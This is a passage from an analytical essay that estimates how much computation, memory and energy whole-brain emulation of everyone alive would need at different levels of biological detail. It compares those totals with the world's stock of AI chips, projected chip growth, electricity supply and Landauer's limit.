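Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figures for levels 4 to 6 give totals of 8.3 × 10^27 to 8.3 × 10^34 FLOP/s for everyone alive. The poll is weak evidence that the answer lies in that range. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. He has a similar worry about his own interviews, since the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates.

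Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, mentions that he once used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s "to be on the safe side", which corresponds to levels 5 and 6. But he also gives a reason to think that 10^22 is too high. Graphics processors with about 10^11 FLOP/s could already recognise speech fairly well. If a brain needs 10^22, such a processor has only 10^−11 of its computing power, less than one neuron's share. Recognising speech surely takes more of the brain than that. Like other arguments based on task performance, this one is weaker evidence about emulation.

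Emulations might also become less detailed as their builders gain experience. Sandberg and Bostrom note that early builders may include more detail than they need because they won't yet know what they can leave out. Nobody is likely to emulate billions of people with a first-generation method, so the requirements of a mature method are more relevant to the total.

### Working out what each part does

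In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, criticized the *Roadmap* for focusing almost entirely on acquiring data about the brain's structure and not explicitly addressing system identification, the problem on which the choice of level depends. System identification means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs.

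Koene compares this to testing an unfamiliar computer component. The tester needs to know whether each voltage is above or below a threshold, and can ignore the heat the component gives off. For a piece of brain, researchers would likewise decide which signals matter, measure them, and look for a function that turns inputs into outputs. They wouldn't have to choose a level of detail in advance, because the measurements would show how complicated the function needs to be.

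His main example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Koene takes it as evidence that the timing and pattern of spikes often provide enough detail. Carlsmith cites a 2007 model that predicted the firing of one area of a rat's hippocampus from the firing of another, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy. He also describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its membrane and branches seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, such as multiplying and taking a logarithm, which a computer could perform directly.

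Koene's criticism is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom do describe estimating a model's settings from images as the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. System identification has difficulties too. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons in the stomach control its muscles with a steady rhythm. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms, so a model can reproduce the rhythm without having the right settings. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the real neurons also change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, and that most models can't. A function that fits recordings made under a few conditions may fail under others.

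Many of the necessary recordings won't exist for large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will map the wiring of mammalian brains long before they can record most individual neurons, so they will have to infer what a neuron does from its structure. Researchers have made some progress with synapses. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in the mouse cortex.

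Koene guesses that an emulation would work mainly at one level of detail and go deeper in some places or at some times. He thinks it is less likely that anyone will have to map all the proteins or molecules in a brain. But even a little extra detail could account for most of the computation. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, level 6 takes about 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron, so modelling 86 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at that level would take as much computing power as a spiking model of the whole brain at 10^16 FLOP/s. At level 5, using the printed figure of 10^22 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the same computing power would be enough for 86,000 neurons.

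### Signals other than spikes

Neurons and glia also communicate without spikes. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia and affect nearby neurons. Neuromodulators diffuse through the fluid between cells. Gap junctions are tiny channels that carry current directly between two neurons. Carlsmith accepts that such signals may affect what a person does, but assumes that they need much less computation than spikes and learning, mainly because the signals are slow or come from few sources.

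Rough counts suggest it is plausible, but not certain, that glia would add little computation. A brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia. Calcium levels in glia change over seconds, so suppose each cell is updated ten times a second, with 100 operations per update. That would take 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the lower spiking estimate of 10^15. But if different parts of a glial cell act separately, and each cell needs 1,000 compartments, the requirement rises to 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that detailed glia would increase an emulation's memory at least tenfold, but its computation by much less because glia are slow.

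The computing power needed to simulate neuromodulators depends on how far they spread. Nitric oxide, which Sandberg and Bostrom mistakenly call nitrous oxide, passes easily through membranes and can reach cells 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres away. Dividing a whole brain into cubes 0.1 millimetres wide gives 1.4 billion cubes. Tracking 200 substances in each one, with 10 operations per update and 10 updates a second, would take only 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Dopamine acts more locally, since a single release is detectable only up to about 0.02 millimetres away. Using cubes 0.01 millimetres wide would raise the figure to 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

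Gap junctions are probably far less numerous than chemical synapses, but current can flow through them at any time, so a program must update them between spikes too. If each neuron had ten gap junctions, with three operations per update and 10^4 updates a second, simulating them would take 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn, citing Brette and colleagues, that gap junctions make a network much harder to simulate.

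Adding all three higher figures to a spiking model of 10^16 FLOP/s would bring it to about 1.5 × 10^17. This could raise a low estimate by a little over one order of magnitude, but would make almost no difference at level 5 or below.

Undiscovered signals are also unlikely to change the total much. Scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around 50 more, based on receptors whose signalling molecule was still unknown. Those would add a quarter to the computation for neuromodulators. There may also be unexpected kinds of signal, since researchers had recently found that a roundworm uses protons to control its defecation. But even a signal that is vital to behaviour can take little computation to model.

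Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need to include neuromodulators and ion channels that have not yet been discovered, somewhat likely that it would need to model diffusing signals, and possible that it would need to include glia. Koene told Muehlhauser that he agreed. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, say that the importance of gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators is poorly understood and that only experiments can determine which details are essential.

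### Detail smaller than the brain's own noise

If an emulation can tolerate random errors as large as the brain's own noise, modellers can leave out any detail with a smaller effect. Sandberg and Bostrom apply this test to numerical precision. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts when neurons fire, with background noise of tens of microvolts, so a model gains little from tracking voltages more finely than that noise.

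Heat constantly jostles molecules with an energy of about 4 × 10^−21 joules, so a model can usually ignore smaller differences in energy. The exceptions are parts of a cell that are isolated from their surroundings and events that end before heat can affect them.

In a 2013 paper that Carlsmith quotes, Sandberg argued that a brain whose functioning depended on microscopic details would behave erratically. Koene told Muehlhauser that the brain seems to do a lot to stay predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts and having groups of neurons carry the same pattern.

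It is hard to know what counts as noise. When a neuron responds differently to the same picture on two occasions, the cause may be its internal state or inputs that nobody recorded. Brette argued in 2015 that much of the apparent randomness might have such causes. A model that treated it all as noise would leave out real signals.

Noise is still a good reason to reject level 10, since heat keeps scrambling the positions of molecules, but it doesn't help much in choosing between levels 4, 5 and 6. The shape of a dendrite and the channels in its membrane are fairly stable from one second to the next and affect a neuron's response every time. Leaving them out could therefore cause a consistent error rather than a random one.

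### Tests in small animals

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They quote the *Roadmap's* range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s per brain, which covers levels 3 to 9. Including level 10, at 10^43 FLOP/s, would widen the spread from 15 orders of magnitude to 28. They don't explain the omission, but elsewhere they call it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron atom by atom for long enough to be useful. They suggest that atomic simulations could instead supply data on ion channels for coarser models.

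One proposal for settling how much detail is necessary is to start with three animals that researchers can measure thoroughly: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record the activity of an animal's neurons, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal's brain, which destroys it. They would build a detailed model from the data and test which features it needs. For example, they could remove the gap junctions or replace branched neurons with point neurons, then check whether the model became worse at predicting recordings they hadn't used to build it. If the extra error was smaller than the normal variation between recordings, they could leave the feature out.

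Since different circuits can produce the same activity, Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to switch individual neurons on and off with light while recording others. This shows which neurons influence which, and puts the circuit into states it wouldn't reach on its own.

Recording methods aren't good enough yet. By September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers had recorded about half of the roundworm's neurons and covered about 80% of the zebrafish's brain. Most of these recordings track calcium at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to show the timing of individual spikes.

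The same problem limits ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests of brain models. A model is given 10 seconds of activity in a zebrafish's brain and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings have one image per second, so a model could score well without getting the timing of any spike right. A good score therefore wouldn't show whether an emulation needs to model spikes.

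Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed another test, which would judge a virtual animal by its behaviour. A simulated fruit fly might have to dodge a threat in flight as well as a real fly does. A model could pass without matching the animal's brain internally, so the test can't distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

The choice of animal also matters. Koene told Muehlhauser that *C. elegans* is an odd stand-in for a human because its neurons don't spike. He also thinks its 302 neurons are more like 302 brain regions, since each has its own sophisticated job. He considers the fruit fly a better choice because it sees, walks and has a brain that works more like a mammal's. Spiking models built from the fly's wiring diagram have predicted how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond, which is encouraging for level 4.

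Results from a fly can't show how much detail a model of a human neuron's dendrites needs, but one proposed experiment could address that more directly. Beniaguev and his colleagues, who needed a deep artificial network to imitate one cortical neuron, suggested trying to teach a real neuron of that type to classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith thinks success at a task thought to need a very large artificial network would be very strong evidence that single neurons can do more than simple models allow. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, is very sceptical that the experiment would work.

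Long-term memory may be the hardest thing to test in small animals. A fruit fly lives only two or three months, so experiments on flies can't show how much chemistry a model needs to preserve a person's memories for decades.

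## The totals compared with existing computers and energy supplies

Depending on the level of detail an emulation needs, the AI chips sold so far could do the arithmetic for about 50 million people (at 10^15 FLOP/s each) or about five (at 10^22 FLOP/s each). They have enough memory for a few hundred to a few thousand people.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how many AI chips exist. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts these estimates to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were probably running, since chips take a few months to install.

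Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that pace has continued, companies will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and about 42 million will be running.

Data on individual sites suggest a similar number. According to Epoch AI, the five largest AI data centres have 4.85 million H100-equivalents, and their computing equipment draws 4.4 gigawatts, or about 910 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites it tracks would power 17 million H100-equivalents. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the tracked sites' share of the world's AI computing at 44%, which implies a world total of about 39 million. This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI presumably used its own count of chips to calculate that share.

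An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, 50 million H100-equivalents have a combined peak of 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table shows how many people they could emulate at peak and at 1% of peak, which is about the fraction CerebroSim achieved.

| FLOP/s per brain | People at peak performance | People at 1% of peak |
|---|---|---|
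| 10^15 | 50 million | 500,000 |
| 10^16 | 5 million | 50,000 |
| 10^18 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 10^22 | 5 | none |

The largest of these numbers is only 0.6% of the people alive. That is still far more than in 2015, when, by Grace's figures, all the world's computers could have emulated 200 to 1,500 people at 10^18 FLOP/s each.

Each of the five brains emulated at 10^22 FLOP/s would also have to be split between several sites. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, about 15% of what one such brain needs. Splitting a brain between cities would delay the signals between its parts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, one site could reach 10^22 FLOP/s by mid-2028, or by 2032 if the emulation ran at only 1% of the chips' peak speed.

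### How long growth would take

If capacity keeps multiplying by the same factor each year, the time needed to reach a total is

> years = log(total / present capacity) / log(growth factor)

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, emulating everyone would take 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Computing capacity would reach that total in 5.3 years if it grew 2.6-fold a year from 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Each further tenfold increase in the requirement would add 2.4 years.

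The last column of the table assumes that spending on chips stops growing after 2026 but chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. The column starts from the 30 million H100-equivalents that companies probably bought in 2026 and does not subtract old chips as they are retired, so its dates are somewhat early.

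| FLOP/s per brain | Total for 8.3 billion people | Year reached at 2.6-fold growth | Year reached with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 10^16 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 2034 | 2050 |
| 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 2039 | 2067 |
| 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^31 | 2049 | 2100 |
| 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^34 | 2056 | 2125 |
| 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^39 | 2068 | 2160s |
| 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 | 2099 | 2270s |

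These dates assume peak performance. If programs use only 1% of it, the dates in the third column would be about five years later and those in the last about 17 years later. Emulating the UN's projected peak population of 10.3 billion would add less than three months at the faster rate. An error of 50% in the estimated stock of chips would shift the dates by about five months.

Growth of 2.6-fold a year almost certainly can't continue long enough to reach the larger totals. Much of it comes from spending, which the biggest cloud companies have been increasing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If that investment grew by 70% a year, it would reach about $14 trillion a year after five more years and equal the world's current annual output in less than nine. Epoch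 AI concludes that such growth could continue only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

Buying an H100 for every living person would cost $208 trillion, about two years of world output, at the typical price of $25,000 used by Epoch AI. Later chips will do the same work for less, but even the lowest total would still be enormously expensive.

Growth in computing capacity already shows some signs of strain. According to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of five big American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, though its case study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

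Some past improvement came from using fewer bits in each operation, and this source has also nearly run out. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

### Memory

Memory may delay emulation more than arithmetic does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking model of one brain needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, or 8 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. This format is fairly compact, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, which leaves about three for the synapse's strength and recent activity. A brain with only 10^14 synapses would need 800 terabytes in the same format.

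Emulating 8.3 billion people would require 6.6 × 10^24 to 6.6 × 10^25 bytes of memory. The world's factories probably make a few tens of exabytes (10^18 bytes) of working memory a year for all devices combined. At that rate, they would need at least 100,000 years to make the lower amount and more than a million years to make the higher one.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so one brain would fill 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Fifty million H100s could hold 500 to 5,000 people. Newer chips don't change this total much. Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes but does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the memory per H100-equivalent is about the same.

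If the total memory on AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year, along with their arithmetic capacity, it would reach the amount needed for everyone between about 2042 and 2044. That is at least ten years after arithmetic capacity reaches the lowest total. These dates may be too optimistic, since fast memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on making more AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Cheaper storage is plentiful but too slow to run an emulation, though it could hold a paused one. A fast solid-state drive takes several minutes to read everything on it, whereas a running emulation has to read each synapse's data whenever a spike arrives, which might be once a second.

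An H100's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. The table shows how many H100s each part of emulating one brain needs, if every update reads the stored data once. The first two rows use 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each, and the third uses the *Roadmap's* 10^16 variables at one byte each.

| Model of one brain | H100s for arithmetic | H100s to store the data | H100s to read the data in time |
|---|---|---|---|
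| Spiking neurons, one spike per synapse per second, 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 | 100,000 | 2,400 |
| Spiking neurons, every synapse updated each millisecond, 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| Fully branched neurons, 10^22 FLOP/s | 10 million | 125,000 | 30 million |

Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic in all three cases. A model that updates only when spikes arrive is limited by memory capacity, so it would suit a machine with much more memory per processor than an H100 has, and that memory could be slower and cheaper. A model that updates everything at fixed intervals is limited by memory bandwidth. Fully branched neurons come closest to balancing arithmetic and memory bandwidth because the program uses each variable in many operations every time it reads it.

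An H100 can perform about 300 operations at 16 bits in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Handling a spike might take 10 operations on 8 bytes, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

A chip running a language model reads the model's weights once and uses them for many users' requests at the same time. Emulated people can't share synapse data this way because every person's synapses are different, so running a million people means reading a million sets of synapses.

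For some time, chips' calculating speed grew faster than the rate at which they could read data from memory. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could perform roughly 140 operations for each byte it read, nearly half as many as the H100 of 2022. The B200 reads 8 terabytes a second and performs about as many 16-bit operations per byte as the H100.

Links between chips are another limit. A fruit fly's roughly 50 million synapses need only 400 megabytes at 8 bytes each, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. If a human brain were spread over 100,000 chips, with each neuron's 10,000 targets scattered at random, nearly every spike arriving at a synapse would come from another chip. The chips would have to exchange 10^15 messages a second, which at 8 bytes per message is 80 gigabytes a second into every chip. Keeping neighbouring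 neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic a good deal, since much of the brain's wiring is local.

Zanichelli and colleagues want engineers to design computers that get around the limits on memory and on links between chips. Such computers could change the numbers in the table considerably, but they would still need to store every person's synapses.

### Projections for a single brain

When a human brain can be emulated depends on more than the supply of chips. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), Jun Igarashi extrapolated progress in supercomputers and in mapping the brain's wiring, classifying its cells and recording their activity. He estimates that a cell-by-cell simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034, and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He says a human brain simulation will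 probably come later than 2044 but gives no more specific date.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a marmoset about 630 million, so Igarashi's projections imply a ninefold increase in neuron count in ten years. A human brain has about 140 times as many neurons as a marmoset's. At the same pace, reaching the human brain would take about another 22 years, until the mid-2060s. Igarashi doesn't make this extrapolation, and a change in scanning methods could easily make it wrong.

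His dates are later than the hardware trend suggests. If that trend continues, the world could do the arithmetic for everyone's spiking neurons in the 2030s. The difference probably comes largely from the work of obtaining the biological data. In one map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole human brain would take roughly 300 billion person-hours at that rate, though AI is quickly reducing the work.

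The first human emulation may be delayed by the lack of a brain scan rather than a lack of computing power, but computing power would be a serious constraint on emulating billions of people.

### Power for each level of detail

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs

> 10^15 FLOP/s / 700 W = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

One H100 for each of 8.3 billion people would draw 5.8 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). The world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Emulating everyone at the lowest widely used estimate would therefore take about 1.7 times the current electricity supply, even with perfectly efficient programs.

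The table shows the same calculation for other levels. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions.

| FLOP/s per brain | Power for 8.3 billion people, in watts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 1.7 times the world's electricity |
| 10^16 | 5.8 × 10^13 | 17 times the world's electricity |
| 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^15 | 3% of the sunlight reaching Earth |
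| 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^16 | a third of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 330 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 0.015% of the Sun's output |
| 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.5% of the Sun's output |
| 10^30 | 5.8 × 10^27 | 15 Suns |
| 10^43 | 5.8 × 10^40 | 150 trillion Suns |

The chips, servers and networks at Colossus 2 draw about 845 watts for each H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI adds 20 to 50% for cooling and the rest of the building. At that rate, the lowest total would need 8 to 11 terawatts.

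The power figures for spiking models cover only arithmetic, as do the FLOP/s they are calculated from, and memory could add much more. Although nobody would build the machine this way, if everyone's synapses were stored in H100s, at 100,000 chips per person, and each chip idled at 70 watts, the chips would draw 5.8 × 10^16 watts, or a third of the sunlight reaching Earth.

Heat would become a problem on Earth before the supply of energy did. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, machines running on nuclear power would release about 11 watts for every square metre of the planet's surface, compared with the 4 or so watts per square metre trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but the panels would have to cover a large part of the Earth. With today's chips, emulations that need more than 10^19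 FLOP/s per brain would have to run in space.

Epoch AI describes the growth in chips' energy efficiency both as roughly 40% a year and as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example, Nvidia's B200, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which fits the slower rate better. At that slower rate, efficiency improves tenfold every nine years, so it would take 63 years for 10^22 FLOP/s per brain to need only as much power as 10^15 FLOP/s needs on an H100.

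### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The trend in efficiency can't continue forever with ordinary computing, because Landauer's principle puts a floor under it. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. Physics doesn't allow that lost disorder to vanish, so the surroundings have to take it up as heat. The least possible energy is

> E = k × T × ln 2

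where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about 240 million times as much.

If each operation erased one bit at the minimum energy, emulating everyone at 10^15 FLOP/s per person would take 24 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles. At 10^22 FLOP/s per person it would take 240 gigawatts, or 7% of the world's electricity. At 10^25 it would take 240 terawatts, about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth.

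Real operations would need more than this. Adding two 16-bit numbers and keeping only the result discards about 16 bits, and an ordinary arithmetic circuit erases many more along the way. The Sun's entire output could power 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second at room temperature, which is 16 million times the total for level 9. One star could therefore power any level up to 9, even if each operation erased a million bits.

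Computers running at room temperature would need the power output of at least 620,000 Suns to reach Level 10's total of 8.3 × 10^52 FLOP/s. Tracking every atom with an ordinary force field would need the output of about 90 million Suns.

A colder computer has a lower minimum power requirement, but at 10 kelvins, level 10 would still need the output of more than 20,000 Suns. Cold objects also radiate heat very slowly. To radiate the Sun's output at 10 kelvins, a machine would need a surface as large as that of a sphere about 1,500 times as wide as Earth's orbit, and signals would take more than two weeks to cross a sphere that size.

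The principle applies only to erasing information. In theory, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could use less energy than the limit. The laws governing the motion of atoms also work in reverse, so molecular dynamics would suit such a machine unusually well. But nobody has built a reversible computer that could replace an H100, and such a machine would have to avoid nearly all erasure to bring level 10's power use within one star's output.

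### The brain's 20 watts

At 20 watts each, all 8.3 billion living human brains use 0.17 terawatts, equal to about 5% of the world's electricity generation. An H100 draws 35 times as much power as a brain, so if its 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to emulate one, chips would have to become 35 times more efficient to match the brain. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would match the brain's efficiency around 2036, or around 2045 if emulation takes 10^16 FLOP/s. These estimates again count only arithmetic at peak performance.

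More detailed models would use more power than the brain, even on conventional chips that reached the theoretical minimum energy per operation. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, emulating one person at 10^22 FLOP/s would take at least 29 watts. The minimum per person rises to 29 kilowatts at 10^25 FLOP/s and 2.9 gigawatts at 10^30 FLOP/s, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

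The brain avoids these demands because it doesn't calculate its own chemistry. A calcium ion drifts across a synapse on its own, but a computer simulating the ion has to calculate every step of its path, whether or not the path affects what the person thinks or does.
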